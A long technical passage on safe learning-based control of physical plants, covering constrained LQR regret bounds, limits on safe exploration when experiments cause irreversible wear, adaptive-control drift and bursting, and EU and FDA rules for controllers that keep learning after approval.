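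The learned policy trains in the model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learned policy then receives only the reward the cautious policy could be sure of earning, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, which limits poor performance during learning as well as at the end.

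They tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met the safety constraint throughout. Vignola and colleagues ran a similar test three times, measuring safety by the energy the car lost in collisions. Their car also improved while keeping this loss within the set limit, but it lost more energy when they required safety only on average across the ensemble.

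These results on real hardware are encouraging, but there are too few to say much about rare failures. Even five repetitions without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### What safety costs in performance

Safety constraints can reduce performance because the best safe controller may be worse than the best unrestricted one and may take longer to find. Naveed and colleagues' controller runs an experiment only if it can verify that the plan is safe and that the extra cost fits within a budget for the whole mission. Otherwise it continues with the safe plan it already has.

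Earlier methods for LQR with constraints guaranteed regret of order T^(2/3), while √T is possible without constraints. Two recent results show that constraints need not worsen the rate.

Schiffer and Janson prove a √T bound for plants with one state and one input, using room temperature as an example. They compare their algorithm with the best truncated linear controller. That controller follows an ordinary feedback rule unless the rule would take the expected next state outside its limits, and then it puts the expected next state exactly at the limit. Suppose the heated room's expected next error must stay between −0.5 and 2 degrees. When the room is 3 degrees too cold, the ordinary rule, with a gain of −0.54, supplies 1.62 units of heat and leaves it 1.08 degrees too cold. The truncated rule supplies 2.2 units and leaves it 0.5 degrees too cold. When the room is 3 degrees too warm, both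 rules do the same thing.

A linear rule does badly by comparison. With unbounded noise, the only linear rule that always respects such limits is the one that cancels the whole error at every step. In the room, its control cost is 1.81 per step, compared with 1.48 for the best unconstrained rule. Earlier work measured regret against the best safe linear rule, so Schiffer and Janson achieve a better regret rate even though they compare against a stronger rule.

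Their most surprising finding is that a constraint can speed up learning. Whenever the limit takes effect, the controller departs from its usual feedback rule. This helps to separate a from b, just as deliberately changing the gain partway through does. If the limit rarely takes effect, the problem is almost unconstrained, and the usual methods give √T regret. Regret cannot grow more slowly than that in general, because a constraint loose enough never to take effect leaves the unconstrained problem unchanged.

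The argument depends on the system having only one state variable, and on limiting the expected state. The designer must also know the noise distribution, and extreme noise values must be no more common than under a normal distribution.

Hutchinson and colleagues extend the √T rate to plants with many states and inputs. In their setting, normally distributed noise disturbs every state, and each limit holds at each step with a set probability. The designer must know a bound on the size of the dynamics and have the starting controller described earlier, which satisfies the limits with a margin.

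After an initial period of random inputs, their algorithm proceeds in phases, starting a new one whenever its information about the plant has roughly doubled. In each phase it does the following:

1. It finds the policy that would have the lowest cost if the most favourable plausible model were true.
2. It adds an allowance for model error to the variation that this policy would cause in the constrained quantity.
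3. If the total is too high, it mixes the policy with the safe starting controller until the total is acceptable.
4. It moves to the new mixture gradually, so that the plant's actual variation stays close to the calculated value at every step.

For example, suppose the permitted variance is 4. The favourable policy has a predicted variance of 4 plus an allowance of 1, and the safe controller has a total of 2. The algorithm gives the favourable policy a weight of two thirds, because ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 2 = 4. As data accumulate, the allowance shrinks and the weight approaches one, so the variance limit restricts the controller most at the beginning, when its model is least accurate.

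The guarantee also keeps the inputs within their limits only with a set probability, because a linear rule responds to an unusually large disturbance with an unusually large input. A real valve would stop at fully open, and the theorem does not cover how the plant behaves once that happens.

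## When no safe experiment can settle the question

The safe-exploration methods in the last section assume that the controller can keep collecting useful data without going beyond what is already known to be safe. This assumption fails on some plants, and Saligrama (2026) proves in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt* that every safe controller on such a plant loses a fixed share of the achievable performance, however long it explores.

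Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that standard exploration methods assume a system can get back from any state it reaches, but most physical systems would break before they were properly explored. They restricted exploration to actions that leave a way back, and accepted that the result might be suboptimal. Saligrama works out when this restriction lowers performance permanently, and by how much.

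### Evidence has to come before the action

Take a machine that may be healthy or worn. Running it hard would pay well if it is healthy and wreck it if it is worn. The argument goes as follows:

1. The operator has to approve the controller before anyone knows which machine it will run. The controller may treat the two differently once it has data, but its rule as a whole must keep the risk of breaking a limit below a set level on both.
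2. Running hard is irreversible on a worn machine. After a certain point, no later choice of actions could keep it within its limits.
3. The controller may therefore pass that point only if its data already make a worn machine very unlikely. The result of running hard would be informative, but it arrives after the damage.
4. If everything gentle enough for a worn machine reveals too little, the controller can seldom justify running hard. On a healthy machine, it loses whatever that would have earned.

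Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which no safe continuation remains if a still-plausible model is the true one. Commitment is separate from the switch, since a controller can commit during commissioning through one overly bold experiment, or run for years after the switch without committing.

Precommitment information is the most evidence a safe controller can collect before it commits. Saligrama measures it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the true model to its probability under the alternative. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.7. The data include the controller's decision to commit but not later sensor readings.

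### A machine with limited headroom

In Saligrama's main example, the controller picks a command u between 0 and some maximum at each step and earns a reward of u. Let the maximum be 1. The command also uses up thermal headroom d, which must never fall below zero:

d(t+1) = d(t) − θ·u(t)²

The wear rate θ is 0 for a healthy machine and 1 for a worn one, and the headroom starts at d₀ = 2. The controller cannot read the headroom. Its sensor shows θ·u plus noise with variance σ² = 1.

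On a healthy machine, the best plan is full command at every step, which gives a total reward of T over T steps. On a worn machine, the squared commands can add up to at most d₀/θ, or 2, so the best plan is to use the same command at every step, which gives √(2T). Over 1,000 steps the rewards are 1,000 and about 45, so knowing that the machine is healthy would be worth about 955.

A command of size u supplies θ²u²/(2σ²) nats of evidence. Before commitment the squares add up to at most d₀/θ, so the total evidence is at most

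θ²/(2σ²) · d₀/θ = θ·d₀/(2σ²)

With these numbers the limit is 1 nat. Evidence and wear both grow with the square of the command, so the controller cannot get more evidence by dividing its budget differently.

The controller needs much more evidence. Saligrama allows at most a 1/T² chance of ruining a worn machine over a run of T steps, so that accidents barely affect the average reward. To be that sure, the controller needs data that are about T² times more probable if the machine is healthy than if it is worn, which is 2 log T nats of evidence. That is 13.8 nats for 1,000 steps and 27.6 for a million.

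The resulting loss follows from an inequality that holds for any decision rule. If I is the information available before commitment, then

P(never commits, if healthy) + P(commits, if worn) ≥ ½·e^(−I)

For I = 1, the right-hand side is 0.18. The chance of committing on a worn machine over 1,000 steps must not exceed one in a million, so the controller must hold back on a healthy machine at least 18% of the time. It therefore loses roughly 18% of the advantage of knowing the machine, apart from lower-order terms. That is about 176 units of reward over 1,000 steps. Regret grows linearly with T, whereas ordinary LQR allows √T regret.

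The 18% is only a lower bound, because the inequality is loose. The exact form of Saligrama's bound puts about 90% of the advantage out of reach at 1,000 steps and 96% at a million. Even these figures understate that share in this example. With 1 nat of data from this sensor, the best possible test with a one-in-a-million error rate would recognise a healthy machine about once in 2,400 runs, so in practice a safe controller has to treat every machine as worn.

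### Why a longer window does not help

Two commands at full strength use up a worn machine's entire budget and supply the entire nat. A thousand commands of 0.045 also supply 1 nat, as do a million smaller ones. The controller can therefore learn in two steps everything it could safely learn in a year. Waiting after that doesn't help, because with a command of zero the sensor shows only noise on either machine. A longer horizon makes the problem harder, since the evidence required keeps rising. A better method of analysis can't help either, because the budget limits how much information the data contain.

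The guaranteed loss rises when the worn machine is less fragile. With a wear rate of 0.1, the budget is 20 and the controller can safely earn 141 over 1,000 steps, but it can collect only 0.1 nats of information, and the guaranteed loss goes up from 176 to about 388. Saligrama proves that if every wear rate from zero to some maximum is plausible, the guaranteed loss approaches half of what a healthy machine could earn.

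Regret grows linearly only if the healthy machine loses no headroom. If it loses headroom at a rate of 0.25, even a controller given that rate in advance could earn only 89 over 1,000 steps, about 45 more than it would by treating the machine as worn. A fixed share of that advantage is still unattainable, but the advantage grows only as √T, so the regret is of order √T, which would be unremarkable in LQR.

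Saligrama also finds the obstruction in a constrained version of LQR. Two actuators can each push the plant's state up or down. One has a hidden margin that shrinks with the square of its input, so pushing in either direction uses it up and reversing the input does not restore it. A controller given the identity of the vulnerable actuator would use the other to hold the state on target. The learner measures the state exactly, but the state responds identically to both actuators, so only a noisy reading of the vulnerable actuator's input can tell them apart. Before commitment, this reading provides at most about 2·d₀/σ² nats of information. Regret is linear if the penalty on control effort is low enough for accurate regulation to be worthwhile.

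A designer can calculate the information limit before commissioning starts if the plant is linear and its only disturbance is normally distributed sensor noise, with variance σ². If all the safe experiments fall within a single quadratic wear budget, the limit is that budget times the highest ratio of information to wear that any experiment achieves, divided by 2σ². Commissioning can't succeed if the limit is low, and it may still fail if the limit is high. There may be no single safe plan that includes all the experiments needed to rule out the different alternatives, or the controller may have the evidence but be unable to switch safely to the better way of running the plant.

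### Brakes that can be tested every time

In Saligrama's contrasting example, a vehicle repeatedly drives toward a wall one unit away. The controller chooses the speed, which is also the reward, and then brakes as hard as it can. The braking strength θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the true value is 1. From speed v the vehicle stops within v²/(2θ), so the fastest safe speed is √(2θ). A controller that knows θ can drive at 1.41, while one that assumes the weakest brakes can only drive at 1. If it never updated that assumption, it would lose 0.41 in reward on every trip.

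But each stop keeps the vehicle safe and also measures θ, with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The vehicle then returns to its starting point with its brakes unchanged, so evidence grows in proportion to the number of trips. The controller sets its speed from the lower end of a confidence interval that is valid at all times simultaneously. When its estimate is close to the truth, this allows a speed of about 1.27 after 100 trips and 1.37 after 1,000. The loss per trip shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of trips, so regret grows as √(T log T). In 20,000 simulated runs of 5,000 trips each, the vehicle never hit the wall.

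Certainty equivalence fails badly here because a controller that treats its average reading as the true braking strength overestimates half the time, and every overestimate causes a collision. More data shrink the overshoot but don't make it less likely. The chance of at least one collision is 50% by the second trip, 82% by the eleventh and 94% by the hundred-and-first. Small errors do little harm in LQR without constraints, but at a hard limit the controller needs a safety margin.

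The recovery proof covers the case of a single unknown number, a known safe direction to guess in, and a reset after each trip. It also assumes that braking does not wear the brakes. If each hard stop shortened their life, the vehicle would have the same difficulty as the machine with limited headroom.

### A better sensor

In the headroom example, the sensor responds to wear only while wear is happening. If the operator installs a gauge that reads the headroom itself, with the same noise, the controller can give one full-strength command, then sit idle and read the gauge. The command lowers a worn machine's headroom from 2 to 1 and leaves a healthy machine's at 2. Each reading gives half a nat of evidence, so on average about 28 readings are enough for a horizon of 1,000 steps and about 55 for a million. The loss falls from a fixed share of the reward to a few dozen idle steps. The experiment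 is no more aggressive than before, but the controller can now measure its effect repeatedly.

The calculation treats the errors in successive readings as independent. If the gauge could drift by a whole unit while the controller was averaging, the extra readings would not distinguish the two machines.

Electric utilities face a similar problem. A transmission line can carry less power when it is hot, and utilities traditionally set its limit from cautious assumptions about the weather. According to the US Department of Energy's *Smart Transmission Tools Modernize America's Power Grid*, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that ratings based on actual wind and weather could raise transfer capability by 10% to 40%. With these measurements, the operator can rule out the worst case without first overloading the line.

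However, a sensor removes only the uncertainty it measures. T&D World's *One Year Later* describes a line run by the utility Great River Energy, where measurements in the summer of 2024 showed that the line could carry 211 megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead of its seasonal rating of 142. Other equipment on the same circuit limited the flow to 173 MVA, so the utility could use only 31 of the extra 69 MVA.

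### A margin that recovers

Suppose the machine regains 0.1 units of headroom at each step, up to the original 2. A longer window now helps, because the controller can use headroom as fast as it returns and collect another 0.05 nats per step. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, it reaches the required 13.8 nats after about 256 steps, a quarter of the run. With a horizon of a million steps, it needs about 530 steps, a negligible fraction of the run.

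How long the controller needs to collect enough information depends on how quickly the machine recovers. If the machine regains only 0.01 units per step, the controller would need about 2,600 steps to collect 13.8 nats, so over a horizon of 1,000 steps it is hardly better off than with no recovery. Over a horizon of a million steps, it needs about 5,300 steps and loses very little.

Room temperature is a margin of this kind. It recovers without any control, so an experiment that brings it near its limit has no lasting effect. The obstruction is therefore more likely to come from wear in a building's equipment than from room temperatures.

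One piece of equipment can have both kinds of margin. A power transformer heats up under load and cools when the load drops. *Transformer overloading a necessary evil but at what cost* (2022) explains that a transformer's life depends mainly on its insulation paper, which deteriorates mostly because of heat. After an overload test, the transformer returns to its normal temperature, but the added aging of its insulation is permanent. A controller that monitored only temperature would therefore treat the test as repeatable without limit, even though each test ages the insulation further.

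### A test rig or a sacrificial unit

If an identical machine is available that nobody depends on, the controller can run it hard and see what happens. NASA's *Space Shuttle Fleet Leader Program at WSTF* describes a large effort of this kind. From 1989, engineers put ground copies of the shuttle's manoeuvring systems through simulated flights and maintenance periods to find age-related failures before they reached the fleet. They fired a leaking thruster on the ground to learn whether a shuttle in orbit could safely do the same. They also fired thrusters with natural and man-made chips in their coatings to learn how the chips grow.

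A rig shows how a type of machine behaves, but the controller needs information about the particular machine it runs. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) notes that nominally identical machines wear at different rates and fail at different times because of manufacturing tolerances, operating conditions and surroundings. In the headroom example, destroying a worn machine would confirm that worn machines lose headroom at a rate of 1, but it would not reveal whether the next machine is worn.

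Rig tests can still narrow the range. If tests on many units showed that none loses headroom faster than 0.25, the safe budget would rise from 2 to 8, and the safe earnings over 1,000 steps would rise from 45 to 89. But the remaining uncertainty would be harder for the controller to resolve, because the limit on evidence would fall to a quarter of a nat.

### Asking someone who knows

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the same obstacle in reinforcement learning in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. They sort known solutions into three groups: those that assume every error is recoverable, those that assume the learner has enough prior knowledge, and those that assume it can get outside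 help.

A learner can instead ask a mentor what to do whenever its situation is unlike any it has met before, and otherwise rely on what it has learned in similar situations. For one such learner, the average loss relative to the mentor and the rate of asking both provably fall to zero over time. For the machine with limited headroom, the mentor could be a technician who inspects it before the controller runs it hard.

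The guarantee is weaker for plants with more state variables. With n variables, the regret bound grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), which is T^0.75 for one variable and T^0.9 for four. The mentor must also be available and know which actions are safe. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that in general a learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The better result holds only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

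### Accepting some risk

An operator might instead accept a higher chance of ruining a worn machine. With the original sensor, the best possible test would let the controller run about 5% of healthy machines hard at a tolerance of 0.1%, and about 41% at a tolerance of 5%. Even at the higher tolerance, regret is still linear because the controller holds back on the other 59% of healthy machines. It also ruins one worn machine in twenty, which may be reasonable for cheap pumps but not for a turbine.

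Risking a violation to learn more is much easier to justify when exceeding the limit slightly does only slight harm. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, study problems such as a drug trial, where the learner chooses a combination of doses each round and observes noisy measures of benefit and side effects. A cautious method uses only combinations that are certainly safe, and it gives up more benefit when the range known to be safe at the start is small. Their method instead picks the most promising combination that could plausibly be safe.

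They prove that the total benefit lost over T rounds grows only as log² T. The total amount by which side effects exceed their limits grows at the same rate if excesses below a small tolerance are ignored. If every excess counts, that total can grow as √T, which averages about 0.001 per round over a million rounds, ignoring constants. They think many real limits can tolerate small excesses, since engineers build wide safety factors into components and a patient's response to a slightly larger dose is practically the same.

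Saligrama notes that the lower bound does not apply when there is a budget for cumulative violations, because the budget permits the experiments near the limit that strict safety forbids. But in Chen and colleagues' setting each round starts afresh, so an excessive dose in one round does not reduce what is safe in the next. On the machine with limited headroom, the damage carries over. Loosening the machine's limit would act like extra starting headroom, and raising d₀ from 2 to 3 increases the available evidence only from 1 nat to 1.5.

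### Settling part of the question

Limited evidence can still be useful when there are more than two possibilities. Saligrama simulates a plant with eight components, one of which is drifting toward its limit. The controller can run normally for 36 steps while it checks one component at a time with a noisy sensor. After that it must protect every component it has not ruled out, and its output falls in proportion to the number it protects. It rules out a component only when the evidence keeps the chance of ruling out the drifting one below one in a million.

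The controller identified the faulty component in only 10.6% of 100,000 trials, but it narrowed the list of candidates in another 88.9%. On average, 3.6 components remained. Its average reward over 1,000 steps was 0.39 per step, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protected all eight components and 1 for one that was told which was faulty. In this example, the controller therefore gained about 28% of the benefit of having that information, mostly without identifying the faulty component.

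## Freezing the model or letting it keep learning

After commissioning, the operator can freeze the fitted model or let the controller keep refitting it to data from normal operation. Refitting lets the model follow changes in the plant that a frozen model would miss, but only if the data contain enough information about those changes.

### What an operator gains by freezing

An engineer can check a fixed controller before approving it. In the heated room with the cost x² + u², the best gain is −0.54, and the room stays stable as long as 0.9 − 0.54·b lies between −1 and 1. This holds for any radiator strength b from zero to about 3.5, so the engineer can approve the controller for that whole range. If the controller recomputed its gain every night, the approval would have to cover every gain it might compute.

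Freezing also allows a fair comparison with the old controller, because the new one doesn't change during the trial. The operator can alternate the two for a few weeks and compare the bills. Freezing simplifies staffing too. An updating controller can change its behaviour at any time, but the people supervising the experiments can leave once a frozen controller has passed its tests.

A fixed linear controller also avoids a type of failure specific to learning. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, point out that outside disturbances do not affect the stability of a fixed linear loop. Once the controller adjusts its own parameters, such disturbances can make a stable loop unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe a slow drift into instability that engineers had not seen in feedback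 systems with fixed parameters.

### Plants that change

The argument for updating the model is that it describes the plant as it was during a short period. That period may have missed whole seasons, and the plant changes afterwards as pumps fail, valves stick and tenants move in. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, used a data-driven model of a university building to compare a static controller with one that relearned. The static controller's performance fell significantly over time, while the relearning one adjusted to the changes.

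One method does its learning away from the building. It refits a neural network that predicts the building's behaviour, retrains the control policy using that network as a simulator, and then installs the new policy. This leaves time for safety checks before each installation. Mixing old data with new stops the network from forgetting earlier conditions. The method assumes that the building changes slowly compared with the time needed to retrain.

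Falling performance doesn't always mean that relearning would help. Suppose the room's radiator loses half its strength. Under the frozen gain of −0.54, the running cost rises from 1.48 to 2.14 per step, but it would still be 2.12 under a controller that knew the new strength exactly. Nearly all the increase comes from the weaker radiator, so the operator should have it repaired.

Other changes do require a new model. In an earlier example, the controller's gain was fitted in spring, when the heating supply was weak, and the controller became unstable in winter because it tried to cancel the room's whole temperature error. The value of updating the model therefore depends on how tightly the controller is tuned as well as on how much the plant changes.

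### Forgetting what the window taught

Normal operation under a fixed gain K reveals only the combination a + K·b, but data from the commissioning period separate a from b. A controller that keeps those data at full weight loses no information by adding more. If the plant changes, however, the controller must discount old data to follow it, and this discounts the commissioning data most because they are the oldest.

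Suppose the room's controller explored by adding random heat of variance 1 to a feedback rule, and that it multiplies the weight of every past step by 0.99 at each new step, which gives it an effective memory of about 100 steps. When exploration ends, it has the equivalent of 100 steps of evidence about the radiator's strength b. After 460 steps without the added heat, that evidence counts for about as much as one step of exploration. The estimate of b hardly moves, because the new data don't contradict it, so the operator sees no warning.

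Then an occupant turns the radiator up by one unit for a single step, just as a draught cools the room by 1.2 degrees. The measured effect of the extra heat is −0.2 degrees instead of 1. The controller averages this with its older, down-weighted data and lowers its estimate of b from 1 to 0.4. If the original 100 steps had kept their full weight, the same event would have moved the estimate by about 0.01.

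In this room, the damage is modest. The new gain of −0.26 raises the running cost by 22% until better data arrive. A similar jump could be much more serious on a plant that needs active control to stay stable.

### Drift

Estimates can also move steadily in the wrong direction while the plant appears to be running well. Rohrs and colleagues analysed controllers that adjust their gains to make a plant behave like a reference model. In the simplest of these, each gain changes at a rate proportional to a measured signal multiplied by the tracking error. Suppose a small disturbance puts a sine wave of the same frequency into both, with amplitudes c and a. The product of two such waves does not average to zero. It averages

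½·a·c·cos φ

where φ is the phase difference between them. Unless φ is 90 degrees, the gain drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

No real model includes all of a plant's fast dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues simulated a plant that the controller treated as first-order, although it also had a pair of fast, well-damped modes. They set a constant target output of 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5·sin 8t. The output settled into a small, regular oscillation, but one gain kept drifting until the fast modes made the loop unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect, but had to be much larger to act as quickly.

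Reducing the disturbance only delays the failure. Because the drift depends on the product of two amplitudes, halving the disturbance makes the failure take about four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Their wider analysis included the self-tuning regulator, which re-estimates its parameters from running data, so the problem extended beyond controllers built around a reference model.

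### Bursts

Drift can also correct itself, though only by disturbing the plant. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a simple example:

y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t)

The controller's model leaves out the constant push a. It estimates the parameter θ₀ as θ̂ and applies u = −θ̂·y + y₀ to hold the output y at a target y₀. When the output equals y₀, the wrong estimate θ̂ = θ₀ + a/y₀ predicts it perfectly, and the updates settle on that value. With θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and y₀ = 1, the estimate settles at 2.4.

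The output is correct, but the loop is close to instability. The real plant multiplies any deviation from the target by −a/y₀, or −0.9, at each step, so small disturbances die away slowly. With Åström's settings for the update rule, the resting point becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.95, and the output starts to swing more and more widely. During large swings the missing push is small compared with the output, so the data move the estimate back toward 1.5 and the swings shrink. Data from this calmer period then return the estimate to its wrong value, and the cycle repeats.

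Control engineers call this bursting. An operator could watch such a plant run perfectly for hundreds of steps and approve it shortly before the next burst.

Åström shows that noise alone can also produce bursts. Updating feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients, making them fluctuate. In a first-order system with a fluctuating coefficient, the output is small most of the time, with large excursions at irregular intervals. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the output's long-run variance is infinite, even though its average returns to zero.

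*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) traces bursts in several widely used algorithms to inputs that vary too little, and suggests ways to avoid the bursts. A better estimator cannot remove the problem entirely, because there is a limit on how well a wide class of estimators can perform in the worst case with such inputs (*Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms*, 1997).

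When a journal published Rohrs and colleagues' paper in 1985, the editor noted that it had already spurred years of discussion and added a commentary by Åström. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, thinks practitioners are right to distrust adaptive control, but describes Rohrs and colleagues' counterexample as an attempt to disqualify every adaptive algorithm. Anderson and Dehghani, in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, report that researchers now understand both bursting and the counterexample and have ways to mitigate them.

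One remedy is to keep the estimates within a range that the designer knows contains the true values. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* does this after every step, and its stability proof holds whether or not the inputs are informative. However, the proof assumes that the controller measures the plant's full state and that the plant never changes. It does not cover hidden fast modes like those in Rohrs and colleagues' simulation, or the ageing that makes updating attractive.

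### Updating only after a large error

Lazic and colleagues used a simpler precaution on the Google server floor. After the switch, their controller kept learning, but only from readings that the model's current prediction missed by more than 2σ. For each variable, σ was the typical size of the model's errors on its training data. They did this to avoid overwhelming the model with steady-state data.

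In control engineering, a dead zone is a range of errors that triggers no learning. It would stop the kind of drift that Rohrs and colleagues found, as long as the disturbance was already present during training. A sinusoidal error peaks at about 1.41 times its root-mean-square size, so it would always stay below the 2σ threshold.

Random noise alone can cross the threshold. If the errors are normally distributed, about 4.6% exceed 2σ even when the model is perfect, which with 30-second steps means about 130 updates a day for each variable. These updates come from the noisiest readings, and a large error may come from a faulty sensor rather than a faulty model.

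The threshold can also miss real changes. If the room's radiator loses a fifth of its strength while the gain stays at −0.54, the closed-loop coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.47, but the share of errors above 2σ rises only from 4.6% to 4.7%. Missing this change does little harm, because the old gain is only 0.3% worse on the control objective than the best new one. In a more sensitive plant, a slow decline could be just as hard to detect and do more harm.

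The day-long tests provide little evidence of how well the rule works over months. Lazic and colleagues note that long-term operation may require more exploration to handle rare conditions and drift, but they don't discuss this further.

### When to explore again

An operator can schedule further exploration or explore again only when there is a sign that the plant has changed. A schedule lets staff choose a convenient time, such as a weekend when the building is empty, and cover each season. But scheduled exploration disturbs the plant even when nothing has changed, and if a pump fails the day after a scheduled window, the controller can be left with a wrong model for months.

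Naug and colleagues describe a performance-based trigger that starts relearning when the average reward over short intervals keeps falling. The trigger responds to what the operator cares about, but a spell of bad weather or a weak radiator can set it off even when no better policy exists.

A trigger based on the model's prediction errors can separate some of these cases. In the room with the weakened radiator, a single prediction error reveals almost nothing, but many together show that the model now underestimates how much of each temperature error persists. A regression of the prediction errors on the temperature would detect this at three standard errors after about 600 steps.

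Even then, the controller could detect only that a + K·b had changed. The radiator might have weakened, or the room might be losing heat more slowly. Normal data would not show which had happened, but a short experiment would. Monitoring can therefore show when an experiment is needed to find out what has changed. Naug and colleagues consider experiments on the real building unacceptable because the system is safety-critical, so their policy explores inside the refitted model instead. That exploration cannot supply information missing from the building's records.

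The operator can also limit what a new round of exploration is allowed to change. Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, start with a list of N possible plants, each with a controller designed for it in advance. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs one controller for a fixed number of steps, adding random noise to the inputs so that the data are informative.
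2. It scores the controller on whether the plant appears stable and whether the data match the plant it was designed for.
3. It chooses the next controller by balancing high scores against the need to try those it has tested least.
4. After a set number of rounds, it commits to the one it has chosen most often.

For a list of N candidates, the number of steps needed to find the right controller grows as N·log² N, compared with N² for their earlier method. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,100 steps against 10,000 when N is 100. Engineers could test and approve every controller on the list beforehand, so re-commissioning would never install an unfamiliar one. The guarantee holds only if the real plant is on the list, and some controllers may destabilise the plant while the algorithm tries them. For an occupied building, the list should contain only controllers that are safe on every plausible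 plant.

### Testing a new policy on old records

Before installing an updated policy, the operator can use records from the old one to estimate how the new one would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation. Some methods reweight the recorded actions by how likely the new policy would have been to choose them. These methods need records from a controller that sometimes varied its actions at random, but ordinary building controllers always respond the same way to the same conditions.

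*Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* therefore fits a model to the building's records and runs the new policy in the model. It repeats the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty and correct for bias. In a simulation with ten policies, its estimates were off by an average of 1.84% for energy cost and 14.1% for comfort cost. That is accurate enough to reject a very uncomfortable policy, but not to choose between two that differ by a few per cent.

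The test was probably fairly easy, because the ten policies had learned by imitation, and a policy that behaves much like the old controller stays close to the conditions in the records. The method is least reliable when a policy departs from those conditions, which is also when the operator most needs a warning.

A model that underestimates the radiator's strength fits the heated room's year of records perfectly. An evaluation using that model could approve the gain of −2.5, which destabilises the real room. Resampling the records would not expose the mistake, because every resample contains the same fixed relation between heat and temperature.

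Anderson explains that a fitted model is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change that the model recommends can cause instability. An operator can therefore change the gain in small steps and check the plant after each one. The commissioning data are also worth keeping because they contain deliberate variation that later records lack. Part of them can be used to test every future policy, at least until the plant has changed too much.

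### What the law says about learning after approval

The European Union's AI Act allows some learning after approval if the provider plans for it. Systems it classes as "high-risk" must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered those changes.

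For a learning controller, such a plan could presumably specify which coefficients may change, within what range, and which tests each update must pass. That would be much easier for a linear model with a few coefficients than for a neural network.

The limits of the exemption are still unclear. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a hospital that runs AI systems from several vendors, one of which updates its system for predicting surgical risk. The update follows the plan and improves accuracy, but a separate alarm system uses the risk scores to set its thresholds and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. A similar problem could arise if room controllers had learned from data at one water temperature and an updated boiler controller then changed it. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

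The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The first group includes safety components in the supply of heating, water, gas and electricity, so it could cover some controllers of district heating networks. The second includes safety components in products such as lifts and gas appliances.

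The 2026 regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules would therefore probably not cover a program that reduces an office's heating bill while separate equipment enforces the temperature limits.

Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption has no provision on learning, so a manufacturer that wants to rely on it may prefer to freeze the model.

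Machinery has a separate EU law, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027 and refers explicitly to "self-evolving behaviour". It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with such behaviour when they ensure a safety function. The manufacturer must consider hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves, and the machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. A robot arm with a learned safety function would come under these rules. A fan may also be machinery, but a program that only chooses the fan's most economical speed would not normally perform a safety function.

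The United States has a more established procedure for medical devices. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Such a plan could cover an insulin pump that refits its model of the patient, but the procedure does not apply to buildings or industrial plants.

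Ordinary building control may therefore fall under none of these three sets of rules. If so, the owner and the installer have to specify in their contract who may update the model, what tests an update must pass, and when the old controller should take over again.
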